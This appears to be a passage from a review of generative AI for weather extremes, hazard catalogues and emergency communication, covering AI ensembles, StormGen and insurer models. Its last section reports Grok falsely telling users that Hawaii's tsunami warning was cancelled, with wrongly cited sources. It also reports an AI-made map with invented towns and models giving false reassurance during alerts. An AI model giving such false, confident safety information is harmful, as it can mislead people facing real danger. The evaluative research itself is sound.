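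When scored against ERA5, FGN and the operational version of GenCast lost much of their advantage over the physics-based ensemble and did worse on some measures. In tests for 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did poorly against the operational analysis. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations. For records set at these stations, FGN's Brier score was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. ERA5 and the operational analysis both use data from stations like these, so the check isn't fully independent, but it supports the main result.

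Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles up to ten days ahead, again over land in 2022: FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. Their main score was a version of the CRPS that covers only values beyond the record, and they used ERA5 as the truth. In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. By day ten, their lead had shrunk to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind, three of them were 16% to 19% better at two days, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

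They then raised the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on how much the most extreme value for the month varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles' lead in two-day heat forecasts grew to between 55% and 62%. This is limited evidence that AI can forecast unprecedented heat, because it rests on only 28 cases, some of which probably came from the same heatwaves, and most of the gain came from places where no such record occurred. The physics-based ensemble gave these extreme records about eight times as much probability as it should have, so the AI ensembles could score better by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases themselves, FGN's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

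The results for cold are more convincing. There were 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record. In two-day forecasts, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one when the extreme cold occurred, and FGN's average error score in those cases was about half the physics-based ensemble's. The wind results were weaker. At longer lead times and higher thresholds, only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage throughout.

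The two studies appear to disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it underestimated the probability of heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated the probability of the most extreme ones. Both can be right, because they used different thresholds, grids and reference datasets. The results support using AI ensembles to forecast record temperatures, but researchers need to repeat the tests over more years and with more station data to show precisely how far beyond the record the AI ensembles' advantage extends.

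### Hurricanes: better tracks, weak winds

AI ensembles have a clearer advantage in forecasting where hurricanes will go. In the cyclone tests by Chalumeau and colleagues, FGN located about 90% of the 2025 storms better than the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's average score corresponds to about 2.5 times as much probability density at the observed position as the physics-based ensemble gave. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds around the storm, regardless of how strong it predicted they would be.

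These tests included only storms that occurred, so they can't show how often a model forecasts a hurricane that never forms. The evidence on tracks isn't unanimous. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, another set of cyclone tests, in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks more accurately than the AI ensembles it was compared with.

FGN's and GenCast's winds were still too weak, perhaps partly because ERA5's cyclone winds are too weak. In tests on storms from 2021 to 2023 that used ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble's winds appeared too strong, but Chalumeau and colleagues attribute this to ERA5. A model can therefore score well by reproducing the bias of the dataset used to evaluate it.

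The AI models learned how wind and pressure vary together. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. The models' storms were therefore too weak in a fairly consistent way, which is easier to correct than an unrealistic combination of strong winds and high pressure.

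Point forecasts show a similar weakness at cyclone landfall. For the 98 cyclones in *Extreme Weather Bench*, the AI models had larger errors in landfall winds than HRES in the Eastern Hemisphere, although they mostly did better on central pressure in the Western Hemisphere.

Weather services are already bringing AI models into operational use and testing them for cyclone forecasting. Evacuation planners need to know several days ahead both where a storm will go and how strong it will be, so better track forecasts alone are not enough. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that their results come from selected past storms and are not guidance on using any of these models for real warnings.

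### Averaging, narrow ensembles or mode collapse?

Averaging explains why AI point forecasts predict too few records and fall further short as records become more extreme. It doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on those records. For heat and cold, the dataset used as the truth can account for the difference. For wind, it's still plausible that the AI models are weaker, because HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset.

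Both physics-based and AI ensembles have had poor spread. The physics-based ensemble's spread was too narrow for temperature near the ground, which is one reason so many heat records were hotter than all its members predicted. For hurricane winds in 2025, its spread was too wide at short and medium lead times, while the spread of FGN and GenCast was too narrow. In both AI ensembles, the observed wind was also too often stronger than any member predicted, which suggests a bias towards weak winds as well as a lack of spread.

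None of these studies demonstrates mode collapse. The weak hurricane winds look more like a shift affecting most storms than the absence of one kind. An ensemble that had stopped producing record heat would give it almost no probability, but FGN's probabilities for heat records added up to nearly the number that occurred. However, these totals combine thousands of locations and many types of weather, so a model could omit one rare type without changing them much. The model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones had normal average scores, and nobody has yet tested the AI ensembles for missing types of storm in the same way.

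## Can generated events fill gaps in short hazard records?

Generated events can show planners kinds of storm, flood or fire that a short record lacks, but they can't show how often those events really happen. In one of the most detailed tests, StormGen, the model of Texas rainstorms, produced realistic new storms after training on only 268 real ones. Its developers warn against counting the generated storms as extra years of data. Insurers, meanwhile, are building sets of events that cover tens of thousands of generated years.

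### Why the record is not enough

Engineers design storm drains and levees for benchmarks such as the 100-year storm, the rainfall that a place has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. One event can change that estimate considerably. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports that the estimate of 100-year, 24-hour rainfall around Houston rose by more than 3 inches (8 centimetres) when the US weather agency NOAA updated its Texas figures in 2018 to include Hurricane Harvey. The new estimate was comparable to the 500-year figure on older maps.

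Houston is relatively well monitored. Rain gauges there and elsewhere may have long records, but each measures a single point and can miss a downpour nearby. Hourly rainfall maps detailed enough to show whole storms go back about two decades at most. Poorer countries often have the least data and the most people at risk. About 1.81 billion people live in homes that a 100-year flood would reach, and 89% of them are in low- and middle-income countries. Many of these countries have fewer weather stations than international standards call for.

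Planners also need to know which places a disaster would hit together. A hazard map might show the flood depth that each town has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year. If two towns flood to these depths independently, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.01%, but if they always flood together it is 1%. The map would be the same in both cases. *Simulating spatial multi-hazards with generative deep learning* (Peard, Mo and Hall, 2026) explains that insurers use event sets for this reason. These are large collections of real or artificial events, with the intensity mapped at every location.

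Older methods can create such events. Physics-based models can simulate them, but this takes a lot of computing power. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest recorded values and extends it to larger ones. Stochastic storm transposition moves real storms from elsewhere in a region to the place of interest. For example, it can move a storm that missed Houston over the city, but it can't create a storm that has never happened anywhere in the region.

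### What StormGen's catalogue contains

StormGen starts with up to six hours of real rainfall and a description of the storm the user wants, including how long it should last, how much rain it should bring and how intense it may become. One network estimates the rest of the storm. A diffusion model then adds variation to all those hours at once, and different random noise produces a different storm from the same start.

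StormGen's developers generated a catalogue of 6,000 storms and checked it for close counterparts to the most severe 2% of storms in an observed reference set, judged by duration and peak rainfall together. The catalogue contained counterparts for 45% of these storms, compared with 33% for an equally large catalogue of observed storms and 3% for a catalogue of relocated storms. Because the confidence intervals for StormGen and the observed catalogue overlap, the developers claim only that StormGen matches a real catalogue.

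The result is less dramatic than it may sound, because storms in "the most severe 2%" occur nearly every year, not once in 50 years. The archive contains 389 storms from ten years, and 2% of those is about eight. Users also specify the duration and intensity they want, which makes it easier for StormGen to match a real storm on those two measures. The "observed" storms are one-hour forecasts from a physics-based model that uses radar and other observations, so StormGen may have learned that model's errors.

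The 3% for relocated storms may also make StormGen look better than it should. Moving a real storm shouldn't blur it, yet the relocated storms kept only 7% of the observed variation at the finest scale, compared with 89% for storms generated by StormGen. So some of the gap could come from how the researchers relocated the storms.

StormGen did well on the check for copying. Its storms were about as far from their nearest training storm as held-out real storms were, while many relocated storms were near-duplicates of training storms. The developers also describe a fairly short training run of 12,000 steps, or about 45 per training storm, whereas the image models that Bonnaire and colleagues studied began copying after about 300 steps per image. The distance comparison covers the catalogue as a whole, so it could miss a few copies.

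### Harvey and the other withheld storms

To test whether StormGen could go beyond its training data, the developers trained it without 96 periods of extreme rainfall, including Harvey. They then gave it the first hours of each withheld storm and had it generate an extreme storm, without specifying the real storm's duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the 32 generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share didn't fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

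This result looks more encouraging than the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which a model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them, but StormGen had an easier task. The developers withheld storms for their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include storms that were as long but weaker, or as intense but shorter. The model also received real rainfall from the start of each withheld storm and an instruction to make it extreme. The test shows that StormGen can generate such storms on request, but it does not show whether the model would generate them at the right rate.

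StormGen's developers generated 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rainfall at about the time of landfall. The continuations lasted 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of the storm, and like Harvey they brought rain in repeated bursts. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median generated storm dropped 268 millimetres in the next 24 hours, and one in ten dropped more than about 460. The reference figure was 168 millimetres, so the median was 60% too high. One storm can't show whether the probabilities were right, but the error is consistent with StormGen's tendency to generate storms that are longer and wetter than real ones.

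If a model makes storms slightly too wet, a planner using it can greatly overestimate how often extreme rainfall occurs. Suppose a place has a 1% yearly chance of a storm with more than 300 millimetres of rain, and the chance falls tenfold with every extra 150 millimetres. If the model makes every storm 10% too wet, a storm that should bring 273 millimetres will bring 300. The true chance of exceeding 273 millimetres is 1.5%, so the planner would overestimate the frequency of storms above 300 millimetres by half.

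StormGen's developers also studied floods by scaling different rainfall patterns so that each brought 429 millimetres in 24 hours, then running them through a simple model of the two watersheds. With 39 historical patterns, the middle 80% of peak flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second. StormGen's patterns gave a similar range, from 3,655 to 9,029. A standard design storm, which spreads the rain evenly over the watersheds, gave a single peak of about 4,642. Engineers who used only the design storm could therefore badly underestimate the flow, even with the correct total rainfall.

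The evidence that StormGen fills gaps in a catalogue of floods is much weaker. The paper reports that adding scenarios to 12 historical storms raised the share of later flood responses with a close match from 72% to 97%, though its introduction gives the figures as 60% and 76%. But those scenarios were altered historical storms used in place of StormGen's output. The paper's comparison of StormGen with NowcastNet, an AI model for short-range rain forecasts, also uses constructed examples, so neither result provides much evidence about StormGen itself.

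### Scenarios or extra years?

The developers say that generated storms can add to short records only if planners treat them as scenarios, not as extra years of data. Generated storms, whether they are copies of past events or new and realistic, add no information about how often such storms occur.

Suppose a town has 20 years of rainfall data, and a storm that would flood its hospital has a true yearly chance of 1%. The record has an 18% chance of including at least one such storm. If it includes exactly one, the storm appears to have a yearly chance of 5%. A model that learns the record's frequencies could then generate 10,000 years of weather with about 500 hospital-flooding storms, all different and physically possible.

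| What the planner counts | Estimated yearly chance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 storm in 20 real years | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 500 storms in 10,000 generated years | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The first interval is too wide to be much use, but it contains the true value of 1%. The second looks precise but excludes the true value. This interval measures only how well the planner knows the model's frequency, so generating more years would narrow it further around the wrong number. If the record contained no such storm, the same mistake could convince the planner that the hospital was safe.

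The planner can still use the 500 storms as scenarios. Suppose the hospital's flood barrier fails in 30% of them. If evidence from the wider region puts the yearly chance of such a storm between 0.5% and 2%, the yearly chance of a failure is between 0.15% and 0.6%. The generated storms provide the 30%, which 20 years of data could not, and the range shows the uncertainty about how often such storms occur. The 30% could still be wrong if the generated storms are too wet or hit the wrong places. StormGen's developers likewise say that its storms can support stress tests now but need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

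### Wind, rain and pressure together

Peard and colleagues built a generative model of storms, which can do damage through wind and rain at once. They used ERA5 data for the Bay of Bengal from 1940 to 2022 and reduced each storm to three maps showing its strongest wind, total rain and lowest pressure at every location.

They first trained a GAN on 1,249 storms, but it became biased towards the more common, less organised ones, a problem much like mode collapse. They then switched to a GAN designed for small datasets and trained it on only the 150 storms with the strongest winds. It generated 914 new storms, which they treated as 500 years' worth.

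The method splits the work between a statistical curve and the GAN:

1. At each location, the researchers fit an extreme value curve to the largest values of wind, rain and low pressure.
2. They use these curves to convert every value to a common scale, so that a value shows how unusual the wind or rain is for that location.
3. The GAN learns how unusual values occur together across locations and across the three variables.
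4. The researchers convert the GAN's output back into wind speeds, rainfall and pressure.

The curves therefore determine how strong an unprecedented wind would be at a given place, and the GAN determines where else the wind would be strong and how much rain would come with it. The correlation between the real and generated patterns of extreme wind was 0.38 when the researchers skipped the curves and only rescaled the data, and 0.84 when they used a bell-curve scale.

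They tested the storms by estimating damage to the region's mangrove forests. The table shows the share of forest a 100-year storm would damage under different assumptions about how extremes coincide.

| Source of storms | Mangroves damaged |
|---|---|
| ERA5 storms | 30% |
| GAN | 29% |
| Extremes strike everywhere at once | 43% |
| Extremes strike each place independently | 16% |

The last two rows represent deliberately extreme assumptions, but planners make the first one whenever they treat a 100-year hazard map as a single storm. The GAN avoided both errors. It still linked wind, rain and low pressure too strongly, but it reproduced their relationships better than a widely used statistical model did.

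The main weakness is that the researchers compared the generated storms only with the GAN's training data. A model that had copied all 150 storms would also have done well by that test, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not properly check for overfitting. They showed the GAN 300,000 images during training, about 2,000 per storm, though they used altered versions of the storms to discourage copying. The curves are also uncertain. Many imply an upper limit on wind speed over land, which may result from having too few storms. The model's estimate that a 500-year storm would damage 33% of the mangroves therefore depends on assumptions that can't be tested with 82 years of weather data.

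### Searching for a worst case

A planner who wants to see one particular disaster can search for it directly. The gray swan factory searches for small changes to real starting weather that lead to a chosen disaster a few days later, rather than learning a distribution of storms. Hakim and Agrawal used it to turn Hurricane Fiona towards the US East Coast.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. Because the whole model is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the forecast. The search minimises a loss with three parts:

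loss = (forecast − target)² + a × (change to starting weather)² + b × (change in first hour)²

The target is very low pressure at the place where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what really happened, and the third discourages noise that would quickly disappear. The search adjusts the starting weather slightly, runs the forecast again and repeats this 1,000 times.

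The method worked for all five hurricanes tested, none of which had reached that stretch of coast in reality. The altered storms reached it with central pressures of 919 to 936 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940. For Hurricane Fiona, changes to the hurricane itself mattered less than changes to the surrounding weather, which shifted a trough in the jet stream that then merged with the storm.

Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting weather, and none produced anything close to this outcome. The search was therefore more efficient than random sampling, but the result also suggests that the outcome is rare, and the method doesn't give its probability. One clue to its probability is that the air in the altered trough was about as cold as the coldest that weather balloons had recorded in the area at that time of year.

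The storm's strength also depends on how heavily the user penalises changes to the starting weather. Making the penalty ten times as large raised Fiona's final pressure from 919 to 950 hPa, and removing it lowered the pressure to 896 hPa. The model's grid squares are about 300 kilometres wide, and its ordinary forecast put Fiona's pressure at about 985 to 990 hPa for much of the period, when the real pressure was 930 to 935 hPa. Versions of the model with finer grids gave similar results for the altered storm, but even these can't resolve a hurricane's core. An emergency manager could use the altered storm to rehearse an evacuation, but not to estimate how likely such a storm is.

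### Catastrophe models for insurers

Insurers have used catastrophe models since the 1980s to estimate their losses from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. To sample the most extreme losses, they need detailed event sets spanning tens of thousands of years. Addor, Hoch and colleagues (2026), of the flood-modelling company Fathom, write that producing these sets with conventional high-resolution climate simulations would take too much computing to be feasible.

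Fathom, owned by the reinsurer Swiss Re, uses diffusion models instead. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, summarising a Financial Times report, says that Fathom trained a model on roughly 1,000 years of climate simulations and used it to generate tens of thousands of years of weather for the projected climate of 2030. A second model divides each 100-kilometre-wide square of the map into 100 squares, each 10 kilometres wide, and fills in the detail. In January, Fathom (2026) announced that it was building 50,000-year sets of flood events with Swiss Re.

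A thousand simulated years is far more data than any rainfall record provides, but it is still short for the rarest events. An event with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 simulated years. A generated set of 50,000 years should contain about 50 such events, but the model has to estimate their frequency and severity from the few extreme events in its training data, if there are any. It will also reproduce any errors in the climate simulations.

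Fathom's published checks address only some of this. *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling* (Marshall, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that floods based on generated weather have similar statistics to floods based on the climate model CESM2. This is evidence that the generative model imitates CESM2 well, but it doesn't show that floods based on CESM2 match real ones. Fathom's *EGU 2026* (2026) describes feeding generated events into models of river flow to check that they are physically plausible. This could reveal rainfall that leads to absurd floods, but it won't catch rain that the atmosphere could never produce if the amounts look reasonable.

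Fathom's scientific director, Oliver Wing, is enthusiastic about the technology but warns that "you can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques." The risk is that the models generate events that look plausible but break the laws of physics. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), an insurance trade publication that covered the same Financial Times report, experts advised treating the models as informed guesses that people still need to evaluate.

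By making models cheaper, the technology could also extend insurance to places that have little of it. According to The Decoder, major modelling firms have skipped regions such as Bangladesh and Brazil because property there is worth less. Verisk uses AI to model extreme wind and rain together instead of one after the other, and Moody's RMS uses it to estimate insured losses from satellite images taken after a disaster.

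Insurers may not buy the most accurate model, however. It might show that losses could be larger than they had assumed, and they might then have to hold more capital. One modeller told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is one unnamed person's opinion, but such a preference would lead insurers to underestimate losses even if every model were unbiased. If five models were right on average, with independent errors of about 20%, an insurer that always bought the lowest estimate would underestimate its losses by about 23% on average. Generative models could make this worse if they make it cheaper to produce competing estimates that nobody can check against a long record.

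### Generated wildfires

Researchers have done much less of this work on wildfires. Xu and colleagues searched two databases for research on predicting how fires spread. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 113 on machine learning in general and 11 on what they counted as generative AI. Seven of the 11 dealt with fire spread or behaviour, and several of those made predictions without generating new fires. The review dates from August 2025, so the count is probably out of date.

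Some of the datasets were very small. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had records of 61 experimental fires in Australian shrubland. They used a GAN to create up to 27 artificial records, then trained a classifier to predict whether a fire would keep spreading. It was right for 90% of 29 other fires, 15 percentage points better than an older statistical method, or about four fires. A second study used 113 experimental fires lit in Canadian conifer forests over 60 years. Adding artificial records raised accuracy from 61% to 74% when a classifier had to distinguish three types of fire.

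Each artificial fire is a row in a table, with values for variables such as wind and fuel, not a map of a fire moving across a landscape. These fires may help mainly because they balance the common and rare types of fire in the training data. Counting the rare fires more than once might do the same, so a fair test would compare the two methods.

Simulators can provide more examples. Cheng and colleagues trained a type of VAE on 40 simulated fires from one part of California and generated 500 more. Each covered eight days of spread and took 0.3 seconds to produce, at least 10,000 times faster than the simulators. A forecasting model trained on the larger set made smaller errors on other simulated fires and on satellite observations of the real Chimney Fire. But one real fire is a very limited test, and all 540 training fires reflect one simulator's assumptions about how fire spreads.

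In the largest project in the review, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on a million simulated fires and tested it on 1,000 real ones. It scored 73% on a measure that rewards finding burned areas without raising false alarms, while three physics-based simulators scored 56% to 63%. This is much stronger evidence that training on simulated fires can help with real ones. However, the test measured how well the model mapped particular fires, not whether it could generate a realistic range of fires or give the most destructive ones the right probability.

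## What has gone wrong when generative tools were used in emergencies?

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok told users that a tsunami warning for Hawaii was over while it was still in force. In January 2026, a US weather office published a wind forecast on a map with towns that don't exist. Nobody has shown that either error hurt anyone. In controlled tests, language models handled many emergency tasks much better when they were given official information, but that didn't fix every problem. Small models also did badly in languages with little training data.

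### The tsunami warning in Hawaii

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The table combines bulletins from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) with a timeline by its director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*.

| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | Earthquake |
| 1:33 pm | Centre issues a tsunami watch and expects the first wave at 7:17 pm |
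| 2:43 pm | Centre issues a tsunami warning |
| 3:23 pm | Time of the cancellation that Grok reported; no bulletin exists |
| 3:51 pm | New bulletin continues the warning |
| 7:10 pm | Tsunami reaches Hawaii |
| 8:09 pm | Gauge at Kahului, Maui, records the highest level, 1.74 metres above normal |
| 10:38 pm | Centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8:58 am, 30 July | Centre cancels the advisory |

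Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a republished SFGATE article, reports that Grok repeatedly told users the centre had cancelled the warning. One reply gave the time as 3:23 pm and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." At 3:23 pm the first wave was still almost four hours away, so nobody could have known there would be no impacts. A deep-ocean sensor had already measured a wave of 0.9 metres, which confirmed a major tsunami.

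Grok incorrectly cited sources for the claim. It may have misinterpreted a page, used an outdated one or made up the cancellation, as language models can do when they lack a fact. X did not respond to SFGATE's request for comment. Four minutes after making the claim, Grok gave another user the correct information, that warnings were active and evacuations were under way, so a simple lack of information seems unlikely. Asking Grok the same question several times might therefore have exposed the error.

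Users could also have checked the official bulletins. From 2:43 pm until 10:38 pm, the latest bulletin always showed that a warning was in force. xAI could have automated this check, because each bulletin has a number, a time and a subject line that gives the current alert level.

It's harder to tell what went wrong with Google's AI summaries, because The Star quotes complaints about them but not the summaries themselves. Social media users said the summaries, which appear above search results, also gave false information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, called it "dangerously wrong". Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it now showed a dedicated alert for the tsunami.

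Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, wrote afterwards that there were no reports of casualties or major damage. Sirens had sounded about once an hour until 6:45 pm, which gave many people another sign that the warning was still active. None of these accounts identifies anyone who stayed near the shore because of a chatbot. Businger argued that officials had warned too broadly, with sirens and evacuations even on south shores where no tsunami waves were noticeable.

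A correct reply to one user may not reach another who has already seen a false one. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, notes that viral posts can receive half their engagement in under two hours, often before a correction appears. Beaty also describes AI-generated videos of giant waves that drew millions of views that evening. The videos are a different problem from false replies, because the generators produced what their users asked for.

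### The invented towns in Idaho

The National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a map on social media with a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* dates the map to 3 January 2026. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild", while "Whata Bod", just to the south, would avoid the larger gusts. Neither place exists, and several other names on the map were also wrong.

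The agency said a local office had used AI to create a base map, the background on which it displays a forecast. The error was therefore in the map, and nothing in the agency's account suggests a fault in the forecast model or its wind probabilities. The invented names resemble the garbled text that image generators often produce.

Anyone who knew the area, or a forecaster who checked the names against an ordinary map, could have noticed the problem. The agency said it had corrected the map quickly, but the post stayed up from Saturday until Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. The previous November, a forecast image from the Rapid City, South Dakota, office had also contained misspelled place names, along with the logo of Google's Gemini. The agency did not confirm whether AI had made that image.

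The forecast was for fairly mild winds, and Mellen reports no harm from the map. Experts quoted in the article worried about public trust, including trust in AI forecast models unrelated to image generators. The same mistake on a tornado warning map could be more serious, because people look for their own town to see whether they are in danger.

### What the cases can't show

These cases show that such failures can happen, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many answers or maps the tools produced and how many were wrong. People share screenshots of alarming mistakes far more often than of correct answers. A chatbot that gets 1% of 9,000 answers wrong makes 90 mistakes, as does one that gets 30% of 300 answers wrong, so both could draw the same number of complaints.

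Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they depend on what journalists and users notice. The AI Incident Database lists three reports about the Idaho map, but all three are news stories about the same image. The lack of proven harm is also weak evidence of safety, because someone who ignored a warning because of a chatbot and escaped unharmed would probably never tell a reporter.

### Does official information prevent false reassurance?

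Controlled tests can measure error rates because researchers choose the questions and count all the answers. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an error much like Grok's. While trying out a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen found that a version without access to alerts answered that there were none when two were active. To see how common this was, Fadurudeen replayed saved real US weather alerts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, using 69 cases with an active alert and 32 from places without one.

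The table counts false reassurance when the model described calm conditions, or said there was no immediate threat, during an alert.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm without an alert | Moderate or greater alarm without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and brief instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
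| No alerts, brief instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Without access to alerts, the model reassured some people who were in danger and alarmed others who were not. Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts didn't help. It disclosed this in only 12 of 69 answers, and false reassurances rose from 26 to 31, though the rise could be due to chance. Access to alerts eliminated false reassurance, but the model also needed instructions for days when there was no alert. False alarms fell from 28 to 10 when Fadurudeen added one sentence to the brief instructions, telling the model to say plainly that there were no alerts and not to invent urgency.

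The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to rate its answers. The first round of rating found false reassurance in 6 of the full system's 66 answers, and the count fell to zero under categories written after that round. The alerts came from four days in late October, and essentially none were for tornadoes or hurricanes. None of the 57 false reassurances explicitly denied that an alert existed, so these errors were milder than the one in Tucson or Hawaii.

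Official data can also be misleading. An early version of the evaluation included ten tsunami warnings that turned out to be test messages. Fadurudeen discovered this only after the model correctly identified one of them as a test. The assistant had no filter to stop it from presenting such a message as a real warning.

### Where the tools helped

Access to information helps models most when a question concerns a specific record. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on wildfire tasks and studied six of them in detail, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 156 questions about US fire records, none of the six got more than 16% right from memory. When they could search the database, all six got at least 88% right, and the four proprietary models got at least 99%.

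Models depend less on supplied documents for general knowledge. In *DisastQA* (2026), a test of disaster questions, GPT-5.2 answered 90% to 96% of questions correctly without documents, across four types of event. It scored 99% to 100% with the correct evidence and 96% to 98% with mixed evidence. Someone who asks how to prepare for a flood is therefore more likely to get a correct answer than someone who asks about a particular past fire.

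Having a model follow an established procedure can also help. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested telephone triage, in which a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. A language model that made the decision directly was right 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 95% when the system had the model choose the appropriate nursing guideline and answer the questions in it. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%. Models without the guidelines recommended more urgent care than necessary in up to half of these scenarios, compared with at most 2% for the full system. In a real emergency, unnecessary referrals at the higher rate could overwhelm a hospital.

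### Reports, forecasts and images

Extra information helped less when models had to make a forecast. Zhao and colleagues asked the six models to predict how many people would be working on a wildfire the next day. None did better than repeating that day's number, which was off by an average of 14.6% of the fire's usual staffing. When the researchers gave the models up to six examples of similar fires and what happened next, five of the six did worse. Two models applied the median change from the examples in 284 and 259 of 300 cases, and that rule had an average error of 24.9%. With better-matched examples, the four proprietary models did about as well as they had with none.

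The models also often missed smoke. When shown one camera image at a time, they detected smoke in 51% to 64% of the 112 images that contained it. When also shown an earlier, clear image from the same camera, they detected it in 55% to 74%, but four of the six models gave more false alarms.

Some apparent errors came from faults in the test data. In 67 aerial images of fires, the recorded temperature topped out at about 187°C, below the 200°C threshold the dataset used to identify flames, so the fires were labelled as smouldering or absent. On one set of temperature questions, 34 of the six models' answers were marked wrong. Fifteen of those concerned such images, so some of them may have been right.

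Situation reports, which tell relief agencies what has happened and what people need, can look complete without containing the key numbers. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 reports written by language models with 121 written by people, across five disasters. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of AI reports scored 0.827 for completeness and the human reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the three main disasters studied, the AI reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the official figures published the same day. They may have left out the other figures rather than misstated them, but a relief planner would still have to look up how many people needed shelter.

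Other evidence on situation reports is more favourable. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that drew on more than 1,100 documents about 13 humanitarian events. Five experienced humanitarian workers saw several strengths in its reports, although some citations were wrong. Citations still help if someone uses them to check the numbers against their sources.

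### Ambiguous calls to the police

Models can also be swayed by details that should not affect a decision. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of simulated emergency calls and had them choose one of five priority levels. They wrote 15 pairs of calls that differed only in a person's religious appearance, gender or race, and collected 19,800 answers in English and Mandarin.

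These details changed the priority of calls describing violence in progress by an average of only 0.015 levels, compared with 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as one about a person loitering. The direction also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag he had left in a subway station, but lowered the priority of a call about a man standing near a monument with a backpack. Most of the ambiguous calls have no clearly correct priority, so these figures measure inconsistency, not an error rate.

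The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about twice as large in English. Testing in only one language would therefore have understated one of the two effects.

### Languages and places with little data

If sparse data cause errors, models should do worst in languages with little text to learn from. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four freely available models on roughly 2,000 sentences about COVID-19 in each of 30 languages. They scored translations by their overlap with human ones and took a score below 20 to indicate substantial information loss. Aya-101, a model designed for many languages, scored 47 when translating from English into Brazilian Portuguese, but only 4.7 into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and 2.0 into Sorani Kurdish.

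On average, three of the four models did worse when translating from English than into English. Emergency services using them could therefore understand messages from residents better than they could send instructions back.

Some of the results need checking. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system, scored 5.6 for Latin American Spanish and 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde, even though Fulfulde has far less text online. For each of four other languages, its scores on two different measures are identical. These results suggest mistakes in the data or the published table. The results for Aya-101 fit the expected pattern better. The models were small or specialised and were tested in 2025, so larger current models may do much better.

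Ticona and Anastasopoulos also asked Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, to rate the urgency of 100 scenarios in 30 languages. It rated a gas leak as critical in English, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the languages, it failed to give a usable rating for more than a fifth of the scenarios. The scenarios were machine-translated, so some of the differences between languages may come from bad translations rather than the model's errors, but a dispatcher who relied on the whole system would get the same ratings either way.

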